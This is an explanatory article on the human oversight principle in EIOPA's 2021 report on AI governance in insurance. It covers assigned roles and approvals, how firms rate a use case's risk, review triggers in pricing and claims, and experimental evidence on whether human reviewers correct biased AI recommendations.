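# The human oversight principle in the 2021 report of EIOPA's expert group on digital ethics in insurance

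## What is the human oversight principle, and who wrote it?

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) is the EU body that coordinates the national supervisors of insurers and pension funds. On 17 June 2021 it published *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles*, a report by a group of outside experts that sets out six principles for how insurance firms should govern their use of artificial intelligence. "Insurance firms" here means both the companies that underwrite insurance and the intermediaries, such as brokers, that sell it. Under the fourth principle, human oversight, firms should keep people involved in an AI system from its design to its daily use, write down who is responsible for what, and train their staff.

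### EIOPA and its expert group

The report grew out of a survey that EIOPA began in the summer of 2018 on how insurers used big data, and tools such as machine learning, in motor and health insurance. About 222 firms from 28 jurisdictions took part, and the insurers among them collected roughly 60% of the premiums in those two lines in their national markets. According to EIOPA's *Big Data Analytics in Motor and Health Insurance* (2019), 31% of the participating firms already used AI or machine learning and another 24% were at the proof-of-concept stage, mostly for pricing, underwriting and claims. EIOPA saw a benefit in fast, accurate assessments with little or no human intervention. It also saw a risk that, without adequate governance, the algorithms would reinforce any bias in the historical data and nobody could meaningfully explain some of their judgements.

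In July 2019 EIOPA (2019) called for candidates for an expert group, citing the complexity of the technology, its possible effects on society and the specific features of insurance. When EIOPA (2019) announced the members that September, it said the group's task was to help draft principles of "digital responsibility", with a particular focus on pricing and underwriting. The group later narrowed the subject to AI, partly to align with other EU-level work.

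The expert group had forty members. Going by the affiliations in the annex to the 2021 report, thirteen came from insurance companies (counting one pension provider), seven from universities, and seven from consultancies and technology advisers, including two independent consultants. Five came from consumer and financial inclusion organisations and three from actuarial associations. The other five came from a broker, an insurers' trade association, a trade union, a law firm and the aircraft maker Airbus. These affiliations are only a rough guide. Lutz Wilhelmy, one of the three chairs, is listed under the Actuarial Association of Europe in the annex but under the reinsurer Swiss Re in the 2019 list. The other chairs were Esko Kivisaari, also of the Actuarial Association of Europe, and Pedro Écija Serrano of the consultancy Grant Thornton.

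Actuaries, who calculate insurance risks, prices and reserves, were the largest profession in the group, as Kivisaari (2020) noted in *Why you should care about ethics in the use of data*. The three chairs each led a workstream: Wilhelmy on fairness, Kivisaari on transparency and explainability, and Écija Serrano on governance. Actuaries may have shaped the chapter on oversight, since much of it extends controls that insurers had long applied to their traditional models.

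The report has limited authority. The expert group's members support the framework as a whole but "do not necessarily agree with every single statement", and the views in it are not necessarily EIOPA's. EIOPA (2021) called the guidance "non-binding and illustrative" when it announced the report, and said it would use the findings to identify possible supervisory initiatives. BETTER FINANCE (2021), a consumer-side participant that represents investors and other users of financial services, welcomed the report as a step towards industry standards and future regulation. Because the report did not bind insurers, any obligation had to come from legislation already in force or from later instruments, among them the EU's AI Act and EIOPA's Opinion of August 2025.

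### Six principles and their source

The expert group started from the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which another expert group, appointed by the European Commission, had written for all sectors. The insurance group adapted the guidelines' seven requirements to its own sector and added proportionality, a familiar idea in insurance law. It applied its principles to each "AI use case", a particular use of AI in a firm, such as pricing motor policies or flagging suspicious claims.

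| Principle | What insurance firms should do | Closest European Commission requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Match governance measures to the possible impact of each use case | None |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Balance the interests of all concerned; monitor and reduce bias | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Transparency and explainability | Fit explanations to the audience; strive for explainable models | Transparency |
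| Human oversight | Keep people adequately involved, with documented roles and training | Human agency and oversight |
| Data governance and record keeping | Use accurate, complete and appropriate data, and keep records | Privacy and data governance |
| Robustness and performance | Use systems fit for their purpose and monitor how they perform | Technical robustness and safety |

The human oversight principle comes from "human agency and oversight" in the Commission's guidelines, but it leaves out agency. In the guidelines, agency means that AI systems should help people make their own informed decisions. The expert group moved that idea into its fairness principle, under which firms should build systems that support consumers in their decisions. The human oversight principle concerns the firm's own staff. Consumers benefit from this oversight but take no part in it.

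Two of the seven requirements have no counterpart in the table. The group left out environmental matters because its scope was already large, and covered social matters under fairness. It linked accountability mainly to transparency and record keeping, which is slightly misleading because the oversight chapter is where the group assigns responsibility for AI systems to particular people.

The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper backing the seven requirements, gives the rule of thumb that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance the system needs. The insurance group adopted the same approach, in which more of one safeguard can make up for less of another.

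### The four demands

The principle is four sentences long, and each sentence carries a demand of its own.

A firm should establish "adequate levels of human oversight throughout the AI system's life cycle". The cycle runs from selecting and cleaning the training data, through choosing the algorithm, calibration and daily operation, to monitoring results and updating the model. Checking the final outputs would therefore not be enough if nobody had reviewed the training data. The expert group set no fixed level of oversight, since what is adequate depends on the risks of the use case and the other safeguards around it.

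The firm should also assign clear roles and responsibilities to the staff involved in AI and document them as part of its ordinary system of governance. It can write a separate AI policy or amend existing documents such as its risk management strategy. Either way, it should review the documents periodically, especially when its use of AI changes materially.

These roles may vary by use case. For example, the company's top executives might have to approve a high-impact system before launch but only receive information about a minor one.

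The last demand is that firms assess how AI affects employees' work, tell them openly what it means for their jobs, and train them to work with it. The expert group wanted the transition to be fair to staff, including salespeople and intermediaries whose performance an AI system evaluates or predicts, and it recommended training for union representatives where relevant. Some of this is employment policy and has little to do with controlling a model. But the training bears directly on oversight, because a claims handler who doesn't know where a system tends to go wrong is poorly placed to correct it.

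### A deliberately wide definition

The expert group defined human oversight as "some form of direct human involvement" in designing, operating, maintaining, adapting or applying an AI system. Specialists often distinguish three kinds of oversight. A human "in the loop" can intervene in each decision. A human "on the loop" helps to design the system and monitors it, stepping in when something looks wrong. A human "in command" oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and whether to use it. In a footnote, the group included all three in its use of "human oversight" and added that readers should understand oversight in this broad sense even where the text has "human in the loop".

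The term "human oversight" covers practices that give customers very different levels of protection. One insurer might price motor policies with a machine-learning model. An analyst cleans the training data, an actuary tests the model before launch, and a small team reads a monthly summary of premiums by customer group, but nobody at the company sees a quote before the customer does. A second insurer could require a claims handler to approve every settlement that a model proposes before the offer goes out.

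There is a case for this breadth. AI in insurance ranges from software that reads scanned documents to models that set health premiums, and requiring human intervention in every system would be pointless for much of it. The group recognised that oversight ranges from complete control by an operator to passive monitoring, but it didn't name the degrees or set a minimum. It also observed that deploying AI will always involve humans in some way. Every firm therefore meets the definition, because somebody always chose the data. What the principle requires beyond that depends on what counts as "adequate" oversight, and so on how a firm rates the use case.

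### The law underneath

The group based the principle legally on Solvency II, the directive that sets capital, governance and risk management rules for insurers. The most important requirement is in Article 41, whose text appears in EIOPA's *General governance requirements*. Insurers must have an effective system of governance, including a transparent organisational structure with "a clear allocation and appropriate segregation of responsibilities". The system must be proportionate to the nature, scale and complexity of the business. Insurers must also have written policies on at least risk management, internal control, internal audit and, where relevant, outsourcing, and must review them every year. The article does not mention AI, but the principle's demand for documented roles is recognisably the same duty applied to AI.

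Solvency II also requires four control functions, called key functions. Risk management identifies and monitors the company's risks, compliance checks that the company follows the law, internal audit independently examines whether the controls work, and the actuarial function oversees the calculation of reserves for future claims. The expert group added the data protection officer to this list. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires one in organisations whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. In the group's view, these roles already form several "lines of defence" against problems with AI. Article 40 of Solvency II (*Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2009) makes the company's administrative, management or supervisory body ultimately responsible for complying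 with the Solvency II rules.

The oversight principle only partly matches the governance structure in Article 41. None of the key functions builds AI systems or works with them every day, so the structure can leave out data scientists and claims staff. The group wrote its list of roles largely to include them. Article 41 also applies only to insurance and reinsurance undertakings, while the group addressed intermediaries as well. For brokers, the principle is therefore a recommendation with no basis in that article.

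### Rating a use case

To decide how much oversight and other governance a use case needs, a firm first carries out what the expert group called an impact assessment. The firm rates both the severity and the likelihood of harm from the system, to consumers or to itself, as low, medium or high. The two ratings together give the level of risk.

| Likelihood of harm | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
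|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

Ten indicators help assess severity. Six concern consumers, including how many people the system affects, whether vulnerable people could suffer, and whether the line of insurance is compulsory or essential. The other four concern the firm, such as whether a failure would interrupt its core business. Seven indicators help assess likelihood, including the degree of automation, the complexity of the model and the use of outside data that the firm cannot properly verify. The group borrowed much of this from assessments insurers already knew, namely the impact assessments under data protection law and the assessment of their own risks and solvency that Solvency II requires. The likelihood indicators are features that tend to accompany problems,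 not measures of how often a given system fails. The annex leaves the medium level for model complexity blank.

A firm may choose how to weight the indicators, provided it does so responsibly. It may classify a use case as high-risk based on a single indicator. It should keep a record of the assessment and name the person or group who carries it out.

Suppose a model flags suspicious motor claims and an investigator decides what to do with them. Motor insurance is compulsory and a claimant's money is at stake, which points to high severity. The indicators for likelihood give different ratings. The group's annex rates fraud management as high under scoring and profiling, but rates a system that only makes recommendations to a human as medium under automation. An insurer that settled on high severity and medium likelihood would arrive at high risk. Following the same method, another insurer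 with an identical system might give more weight to the small number of customers whose claims the model flags, rate severity as medium, and arrive at medium risk.

For human oversight in particular, the expert group thought a system that could badly damage only the insurer would arguably need about as much oversight as one that could badly damage consumers.

A harder problem is that the rating is supposed to determine the oversight, but oversight already affects the rating. A firm that puts an investigator between the model and the decision moves from high to medium on automation. The annex also counts human oversight among the measures that go with a medium score on discrimination. The firm could then cite its lower rating as a reason for less oversight. The group asked firms to reassess whether their mix of safeguards is sufficient once it is in place, but firms will notice the double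 counting only if someone has also recorded how the system would rate with no person involved.

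## Who in an insurer answers for an AI system?

In its 2021 report, EIOPA's expert group recommended that an insurance firm's policy documents describe its processes for AI and the role of each member of staff involved. The firm should assign responsibility for an AI system during its development, introduction and use. It should also have two-way reporting lines between staff and the administrative, management or supervisory body, the term in EU insurance law for the people at the top of the company.

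For high-impact systems, the group also recommended keeping a record of everyone involved in design and implementation, with their responsibilities and training needs. If a pricing model overcharged people, for example, a supervisor could use the record to find out who worked on it. A policy might show only that the data science team tests pricing models.

EIOPA (2026) surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries about generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and found that 49% had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) reports that the share was almost 70% among insurers already using generative AI. These figures are a poor measure of how many insurers have assigned roles, because an insurer could do so in its risk management strategy, which would satisfy the expert group, and an AI policy might cover little more than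 which chatbots staff may use. *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a summary of the same survey by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that far fewer companies had gone beyond a policy and adopted comprehensive AI governance.

### The management board

The executives on the management board bear ultimate responsibility for the firm's use of AI. The group expected them to have a "sufficient understanding" of how the company uses AI and of the risks, because a system that goes wrong can cause a public scandal or even threaten the insurer's solvency. They should receive regular updates, especially on the systems with the greatest potential impact.

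The board also approves the risk management framework, which should cover AI, and tells staff what the company wants from the technology. It can set out these aims in an AI strategy or by updating an existing document such as the IT strategy, so long as staff can find the goals, requirements and responsibilities there.

A board can be ultimately responsible for a system it never saw, because it approved the rules that others used to approve the system. But this only works if the board hears about problems, and the group didn't say how often the board should get updates or what they should contain. It also didn't define a sufficient understanding. A board that reads the error rates and complaints for each important model could say it receives regular updates, but so could one that gets a slide with the number of models in use.

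Shareholders and the supervisory board, where a company has a separate one, typically have a more passive role. They receive information about the company's use of AI, for instance in the annual report.

### The control functions and the data protection officer

The compliance function or the legal department follows changes in the law, updates the firm's policies and communicates them. It also monitors a catalogue of the AI tools in use and makes sure they still comply when the rules change. Developers maintain this catalogue, so compliance officers see only what developers have entered, and the group made nobody responsible for checking that the catalogue is complete. If a marketing team subscribed to an outside AI service without telling the developers, compliance might never hear of it.

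Risk managers review whether the firm's existing controls and tests still work when people intervene less. For example, if an analyst used to catch pricing errors by reading each new tariff, the insurer needs another way to catch them once a model updates the tariff by itself. Risk managers should also expect to strengthen controls on data, since insurers increasingly use novel datasets that may be unfit for purpose or contain prohibited biases.

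In its chapter on human oversight, the group added that some firms might automate parts of model governance and sign-off, to stop manual oversight "becoming a constraint on pace in the market". It didn't say which approvals a firm could safely automate. Automatic approval seems harmless for a small update to software that reads scanned forms, but for a pricing model it could remove the person whom the group tries to keep involved in the rest of the chapter.

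Internal audit examines the quality of the algorithms and their governance, including whether the people who should have reviewed a model did so. Auditors report problems to the risk team, which adds controls. The group hoped that positive audit findings would make AI more trustworthy. This will happen only if auditors understand what they are auditing, but the group set no particular standard of AI knowledge for them.

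The report was more exact about the actuarial function holder, the person responsible for the actuarial function as opposed to those who carry out its work. The holder need not be an AI expert, but must be able to demonstrate enough understanding of the AI techniques that affect actuarial work to challenge them effectively, assess their risks (including ethical ones) and make informed decisions about them. For example, if a machine-learning model's estimate of the reserves for motor injury claims falls by a tenth after retraining, the holder doesn't have to know how to write the training code, but should be able to ask whether the claims have changed or only the model has, and to recognise a poor answer.

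The group also wanted the holder to consider how the principles for AI apply to other complex actuarial models. This makes sense because an unfair premium harms the customer just as much whether it comes from a neural network or a conventional formula.

The data protection officer joins at the start, when the firm should carry out a privacy impact assessment. The firm then has to consider data protection in the tool's design, testing, deployment and results. Starting early helps because an insurer that finds a forbidden data source in a finished model may have to rebuild the model.

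### The people who build, use and support the systems

The group used "developers" to mean data scientists, actuaries and those responsible for deploying AI systems. It said developers should know the area of insurance they are working on and write the ethical principles into their project proposals and delivery plans. They should also give senior management and the control functions access to their catalogue and to the documentation of the controls on each tool.

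End users, such as claims adjusters and marketing staff, may have no background in programming or mathematics, but they contribute knowledge of the work itself. During design, they tell developers what the system must do to be useful, and they may label the examples a model learns from, for instance by marking past claims as fraudulent or legitimate. Once the system is running, they report its shortcomings and suggest improvements.

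When the same adjusters label the training data and check the model's warnings, they can miss their own bias. If they have been too suspicious of claims from one neighbourhood, a model trained on their labels will flag too many of those claims, and its warnings will look right to them. The group recognised that human decisions can be biased as well as automated ones, but it didn't suggest that someone other than the original adjusters review the labels.

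The last two roles on the list are support roles. The IT security officer protects the data and the model, and should reassess that protection regularly. The human resources officer can arrange training for new and existing staff, and should make sure, with help from experts in the company, that people in all the other roles have the skills they need.

The group didn't say who is responsible for suspending an AI system, although it recommended fall-back plans for systems that fail and foresaw that an insurer might have to withdraw a pricing model at short notice. An adjuster who notices that a fraud model has begun to flag every claim from one repair garage is expected to tell the developers, but whether anyone then has to act depends on the insurer's policy.

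### An AI committee and an AI officer

The group described two further bodies that a firm may create if they suit its structure. Both remained optional in EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), and the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) welcomed this approach.

One is a committee that oversees AI across the company. It would bring together experts from the actuarial, risk, compliance, data protection, legal and technology departments and meet at regular intervals to review the systems that the company is developing, deploying or buying. Some large companies already had ethics committees in 2021, and the group suggested merging these with AI or data committees because their work overlaps. The committee would also be an escalation point, the place where staff take a risk that they can't resolve themselves. (A disputed decision about one customer is a separate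 matter and may need a quicker route.)

The group warned such committees against "becoming too formalistic". It also wanted them to be diverse, but the departments it listed don't include claims or sales, so a committee could easily consist of people who never use the systems or talk to customers.

The other option is an AI officer, who would make sure that business and technology teams work consistently. The group sees an advantage in having someone who can concentrate on AI, since most people in the company deal with it alongside their main job. The officer could make each team aware of the rules, keep track of every use case and advise all functions. But the group also warns that the appointment could create parallel responsibilities if the officer isn't fully part of the existing system of governance. A compliance officer and the AI officer might then each assume that the other had checked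 a system.

Firms can avoid some of this duplication by giving responsibility for AI systems to someone already in the governance structure. The group mentioned the actuarial function, the data protection officer and the head of IT. But combining roles may remove a check, as the group's example of who approves AI systems shows.

### Who approves, who gives advice and who is only informed

The group illustrated how roles might change with a system's impact, which the firm rates in its impact assessment. In the table, A stands for approval, C for consultation and I for information.

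| Impact | Management board | Head of IT | Developers | Data protection officer | AI or data officer | Compliance | Risk management | Audit | Actuarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | A | A | A | C | A | A | C | I | C |
| Medium | I | A | A | C | A | C | C | I | C |
| Low | I | I | A | C | C | C | I | I | I |

The board and the compliance function approve only high-impact systems. The head of IT, the developers and the AI officer approve medium-impact systems. If the firm has no AI officer, only technology staff approve these systems, and if the head of IT is also the AI officer, one person gives two of the three approvals. Developers alone approve low-impact systems, so they approve their own work. They still have to consult compliance, the data protection officer and the AI officer, but the expert group didn't say what happens when one of those colleagues objects.

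Risk management never approves anything, and audit is never consulted. There is a good reason to keep audit out of approvals, since auditors would later have to examine their own decision. But the group gave no reason for letting compliance approve high-impact systems and not risk management, when both are control functions. One could argue that risk management should advise and monitor without deciding, but the same could be said of compliance.

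Whoever rates a system's impact therefore in effect chooses who must approve it. The group suggested giving this task to the AI officer, the data protection officer, end users or a data committee, but left the choice to the firm. Two insurers could reasonably rate the model that flags suspicious motor claims differently, and the board and compliance would have to approve it if it were rated high-risk but not if it were rated medium. A project team in a hurry has an obvious reason to prefer the lower rating. An auditor might later spot a convenient rating in the assessment record, but nobody independent has to confirm the rating before launch.

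The developers' column is also hard to apply when the insurer hasn't developed the system. EIOPA found in its 2026 survey that insurers relied heavily on outside providers for generative AI, buying finished products or building on models that others had trained. The group's "developers" include those responsible for deployment, so the team that installs a bought tool could presumably give the approval, though it may know little about how the supplier trained the tool.

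The expert group presented the table as an example and repeated that firms should choose the organisational structure that fits their business. That is reasonable, particularly for a small insurer where one person handles both legal and compliance work and nine separate roles would be absurd. It is less convincing as a defence of the example itself, because the report gives firms little other guidance on who should approve what. Giving one control function a right of approval at medium impact would have added little burden for firms.

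The report is also slightly unclear about which period the table covers. The group introduced it as an example for the design phase but captioned it as one for the development phase. It probably meant the time before launch in both cases, since it wrote of the board approving important systems before they go into production. Changes after launch are a bigger gap. A pricing model that the insurer retrains every month may behave quite differently a year after the board approved it. Elsewhere the group recommended that firms document what counts as a significant change to a model, but it didn't say who should approve such a change.

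### Training and the effect on jobs

The group recommended different training for different roles. Developers should receive regular training in building ethical and trustworthy systems, including topics such as fairness, explainability, accuracy and respect for human autonomy. Teams that use AI need training to make mistakes in deployment less likely. Employees who work alongside a system should have the skills their tasks require. All relevant staff should know how the company uses AI, what the AI produces, and its strengths and limitations. Human resources can organise the courses, and data science departments may also run their own.

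If an insurer starts using a model to predict the performance of its sales staff, the training could help union representatives ask which data the model uses and whether it penalises people who work part-time. Without training, they may only be able to object to the idea in general.

The group recognised that a fraud model may let investigators find patterns they could not have found before, while automated claims handling may fundamentally change or replace other employees' jobs. It asked firms only to assess such effects, including those on workers' rights, and to tell staff about them. It did not ask firms to negotiate over the introduction of a system, retrain staff whose jobs disappear or publish the assessment, and it did not say whether the assessment should come before or after the decision to buy the system.

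The recommendations on training are just as open. The group specified no number of hours, curriculum or test of competence, and it called for regular training only for developers. Some of this freedom is sensible, because an adjuster who reviews fraud alerts and an actuary who validates a pricing model need very different courses. A test would still have been possible, since an insurer could show adjusters old claims in which the model had made known mistakes and count how many they caught. Under the recommendations, a firm could send everyone the same half-hour video and report that it had trained its staff. Even for high-impact systems, the record has to show only what training people need, not whether they received it.

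The AI Act has since added a general duty to promote AI literacy among staff, but insurers may struggle to find people who can teach it. In EIOPA's 2026 survey, insurers named a lack of sufficiently skilled staff among the main obstacles to using generative AI. According to DLA Piper, many had trouble both recruiting suitable people and training existing employees.

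## When should a person check a decision that affects a consumer?

EIOPA's expert group did not want a person to check every decision. For some uses, a person can be most useful long before a customer is involved.

### From design to daily use

In the design phase, developers should take reasonable steps to remove bias from the training data. Deleting a protected characteristic such as ethnic origin is easy, but a complex model can reconstruct it from other variables such as postcode, because some postcodes are home mainly to certain minorities. The group accepted that nobody can remove bias completely and suggested that firms also review the outcomes of high-impact systems. These reviews are difficult in practice because insurers, for good reasons, usually hold no data on ethnicity or religion.

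Developers can also build in guardrails, which stop a system from making or changing certain decisions until a member of staff has checked them. The group recommended these for uses such as pricing and underwriting. For example, an insurer might block any renewal premium increase of more than 10% (an invented figure) until someone checks it. It could also cap the model's output so that vulnerable customers never pay excessive premiums.

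Once the system is running, staff monitor it, adjust it and handle incidents under procedures the firm has already set. They may also review metrics, for instance on how the system affects vulnerable consumers. A claims handler who sees one low offer to an elderly claimant can't tell whether it is part of a pattern, but a monthly comparison of offers by age can reveal one.

Under the strictest measure, an output takes effect only after a person has reviewed and validated it. The group gave large claims and suspected fraud as examples. For pricing, it allowed quotes to take effect immediately if the firm controls the model, keeps records of the data and methods, and offers customers redress.

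### Trading explanation for oversight

The group let firms make up for less human oversight with more explainability, the ability to show how a system arrived at its output, and vice versa. A firm that builds and deploys models automatically, with little human oversight, should either use models that are easier to explain or tighten its controls on data and performance. If a model is hard to explain, the firm may compensate with more human oversight and better data management throughout the life cycle. According to Mondaq's *EIOPA consults on draft opinion on AI governance and risk management*, EIOPA kept this option in the draft of its 2025 Opinion.

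One of the group's examples is a pricing model that automatically selects the best rating factors from a pool of approved variables. Its developers may know how such models work in theory but still struggle to explain a particular premium. The group therefore advised that people challenge the model, in case unnoticed correlations in the data lead to unethical results.

More human oversight only helps if the reviewer has evidence besides the model's output. Software that estimates repair costs from photographs is hard to explain, but the expert group thought insurers should be able to use it because there is no practical alternative. A claims handler can check its estimate by looking at the same photograph or sending an engineer to the car. With pricing, a reviewer can't tell just by looking at a €640 premium that it should have been €580. An actuary can test the pricing model on thousands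 of past policies, but this checks the model overall and does little for a customer who was quoted the wrong price.

LIME, a popular explanation tool, estimates how much each input contributed to a particular output. The group warned that small changes in LIME's settings can produce significantly different explanations, and that such tools may give a false impression of understanding.

### Pricing

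The group wanted a comparatively high level of human oversight in pricing, applied to the model. Experts help to design, calibrate and test the model. They then look for unexpected or discriminatory results and for proxies, variables that stand in for a forbidden one. For example, EU law bars insurers from setting individual premiums by gender, and a motor insurer that used drivers' height or weight would indirectly base premiums on gender. Customer feedback can show effects of a new model on individuals that are hidden in averages. The group suggested analysing feedback and performance more often where prices depend on driving data from the car.

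The expert group was wary of letting staff change individual prices, because customers with similar risks should pay similar prices. If two drivers with the same record get the same quote and one persuades an employee to lower the price, the other pays more for a reason unrelated to risk.

This is a good argument against letting people use discretion, but a weaker one against letting them correct errors. A quote based on a mistyped date of birth also treats similar risks differently, and a person who corrects it restores equal treatment. The group allowed for such corrections in complaints and customer service. However, customers can only complain about errors they can see, so the group's advice to tell them the main factors behind their premium is more important than it may look.

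Guardrails are hard to reconcile with the group's position on individual prices, because when one blocks a steep increase, an employee has to deal with a single customer's price. The group didn't explain how the employee should do this. It would be sensible for the employee to check the data and refer anything odd to the pricing team, but not to set a new price by personal judgement.

### Claims

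In claims handling, a person can usefully review individual cases. The group was concerned about harms such as refusing a legitimate claim, misjudging the cost of repairs, offering an unfair settlement and unreasonably restricting where a claimant can have the car repaired. Small claims may need little oversight, and automating them can speed up payment. For other claims, the group suggested triggers for human review. Its examples for motor insurance were an amount above a certain threshold, a vulnerable claimant, suspected fraud, and the loss of the vehicle for long enough to cause significant disruption. It also wanted people to monitor software that reads forms or images when a firm first introduces it.

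If the insurer applies the monetary trigger to the system's own estimate, a claim that the system has badly undervalued falls below the threshold and nobody sees the mistake. Applying the trigger to the claimant's figure, where there is one, would avoid this.

An insurer often won't know that a customer is vulnerable. The group's examples of people who may be vulnerable include those on low incomes, the recently divorced and victims of domestic violence, and it warned that firms could misuse such information if they collected it. Letting claimants ask for a person to check a decision would catch some of the cases that the data miss.

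The group's four example triggers for a human check don't include refusal, although the group put it first among the harms. An insurer that adopted only these triggers could let a system reject small claims without a person checking them, leaving the claimant to appeal. The list was only illustrative, and refusal would be an obvious addition.

A claims handler can't detect some problems even by reviewing every case. The expert group opposed using behavioural data to estimate the lowest settlement a particular claimant would accept. For many injuries a range of settlements is defensible, so an offer set this way can still look reasonable. A handler who sees only the offer can't tell whether the system has done this, so the practice has to be ruled out in the system's design.

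### Two motor claims

Suppose an insurer sends any motor claim that its system values above €2,000 to a handler. (The group gave no threshold, and all the amounts in this example are fictional.)

The first claimant has scraped her bumper. The insurer's app tells her that software will assess her photographs. It also explains what kind of pictures are needed and whether she can ask for a human expert instead. The system estimates the damage at €450, no trigger applies, and the insurer pays her the same day. Her garage then finds a broken parking sensor behind the bumper and charges €900. She appeals, a handler compares the invoice with the photographs, and the insurer pays the difference. The handler also tells the developers, who can check whether the system has missed sensors in other claims.

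The second claimant can't drive his car after a collision and needs it to get to work. The system estimates €1,700, which is below the threshold, but losing the use of his car triggers a review. No offer goes out until a handler has validated it. The handler notices that the photographs don't show the suspension and sends an engineer, whose inspection raises the estimate to €2,600. If the claimant still finds the offer too low, he can use the company's complaints procedure, go to the regulator or seek legal help.

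The second claimant gets a better check but waits longer, although he needs the money more urgently. The insurer could reduce the delay by putting such claims at the front of the queue. The first claimant depends on her garage to notice the error, and nobody would have discovered it if she had kept the €450 and left the bumper as it was. The group suggested using the need for escalation as a measure of how well a claims model works, but few appeals could mean either that claimants are satisfied or that they have given up.

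### Fraud detection and loss prevention

A fraud score only helps staff decide which claims to investigate first. The group said no model should classify a customer or transaction as fraudulent unless relevant staff are involved. Fraud is a crime in most jurisdictions, and the insurer has to prove it.

The score can still harm honest people. The group recognised that an unjustified investigation is time-consuming and stressful, especially for someone who has just had an accident. It also warned that models that analyse personal networks may penalise people for the characteristics of their friends or family. An investigator can clear an honest claimant, but only after the investigation has begun.

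The group proposed measuring a fraud model by whether investigators accept that the claims it flags deserve investigation. It added that relying on staff opinions could introduce bias, so firms should test the model's fairness separately. This is sound advice, because investigators who trust the score will agree with it whether or not it is right.

The group was inconsistent about whether fraud scores must be explainable. In its chapter on fairness, it required a model to give investigators enough information to understand why it had flagged a claim. In its chapter on transparency, it treated an explainable score as an advantage that firms could do without if they had other safeguards. The stricter version is more convincing, since insurers can withhold details from claimants so that fraudsters don't learn how to avoid detection.

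To help prevent losses, an insurer can use data from cars to advise drivers on their speed or route. The group wanted the advice to be voluntary and said ignoring it should not count against a customer in a later claim. It also wanted people to consider whether the advice is practical. Telling commuters to leave two hours early might be unreasonable even if the roads are safer then.

Because firms can't foresee every such case, staff should follow guiding principles on what to escalate. The firm should also monitor which recommendations a person reviewed and which nobody did, to find errors and differences in how staff interpret the principles. Claims departments could apply this idea by regularly checking a sample of the claims that set off no trigger, to see how many errors the triggers miss.

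### Do reviewers catch errors?

All of this assumes that a reviewer will notice what the system got wrong. The expert group valued the context and common sense that people bring, while accepting that people can be biased too. But in its chapter on human oversight, the group didn't discuss reviewers who defer to the machine. In the passage on fraud detection, the group warned that poor training data could give claims handlers consistently biased recommendations, but it didn't consider whether the handlers would resist them.

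The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested how professionals respond to such recommendations in hiring and lending. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and had decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done many sums or repaid a lot.

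Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received recommendations from a discriminatory AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. The table compares the average results of their choices with the results they would have had by following the AI.

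| AI support | Loan repaid, actual choices (points) | Loan repaid, following the AI | Correct sums, actual choices | Correct sums, following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Discriminatory | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. They no longer did so with the fair AI, while the discriminatory AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, and the professionals' own preferences continued to influence their choices. However, the evidence on gender is less clear than these results suggest, because a separate analysis of the AI's grades found that the grades for gender had only a marginal effect.

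*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, concluded that reviewers showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and not automation bias, the tendency to follow it uncritically. That fits the 55%. But reviewers can reject nearly half of a system's strongest recommendations and still pass on some of its bias, so insurers shouldn't take a high override rate as proof that human review works. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

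Reviewers in a University of Washington experiment followed the AI more readily. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and names or affiliations signalled their race. Participants' choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations. One intervention reduced the bias by only 13%. Equal credentials may partly explain the result, since the files gave participants no other reason to disagree with the AI.

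Human review sometimes works. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, includes the example of child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

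### From hiring to claims handling

A claims handler is in some ways better placed than the people in these experiments. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study saw six characteristics of each applicant and had a few euros at stake. A handler can read the policy, phone the claimant or order an inspection. But a handler may also have a long queue and an employer who wants to keep costs down. In follow-up interviews with thirteen participants, Gaudeul and colleagues found that the interviewees generally put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. A handler who believes the company wants low settlements has little reason to question a low estimate.

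The results therefore probably apply best to quick decisions based on a score and a few facts, such as which suspicious claims to investigate first. They apply less well to a disputed injury claim with a medical report on file.

Monitoring looks like the most useful of the expert group's measures, provided it covers final decisions. Metrics that cover only the system's outputs would miss any bias that handlers add when they override it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommended reviewing overrides and auditing outcomes after people have intervened.

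Redress helps claimants who know that something is wrong, but claimants can't see when others received more for the same damage. It also gives handlers some of the feedback that the interviewed professionals said they lacked, but little of it concerns overpayments, because people rarely appeal against them.

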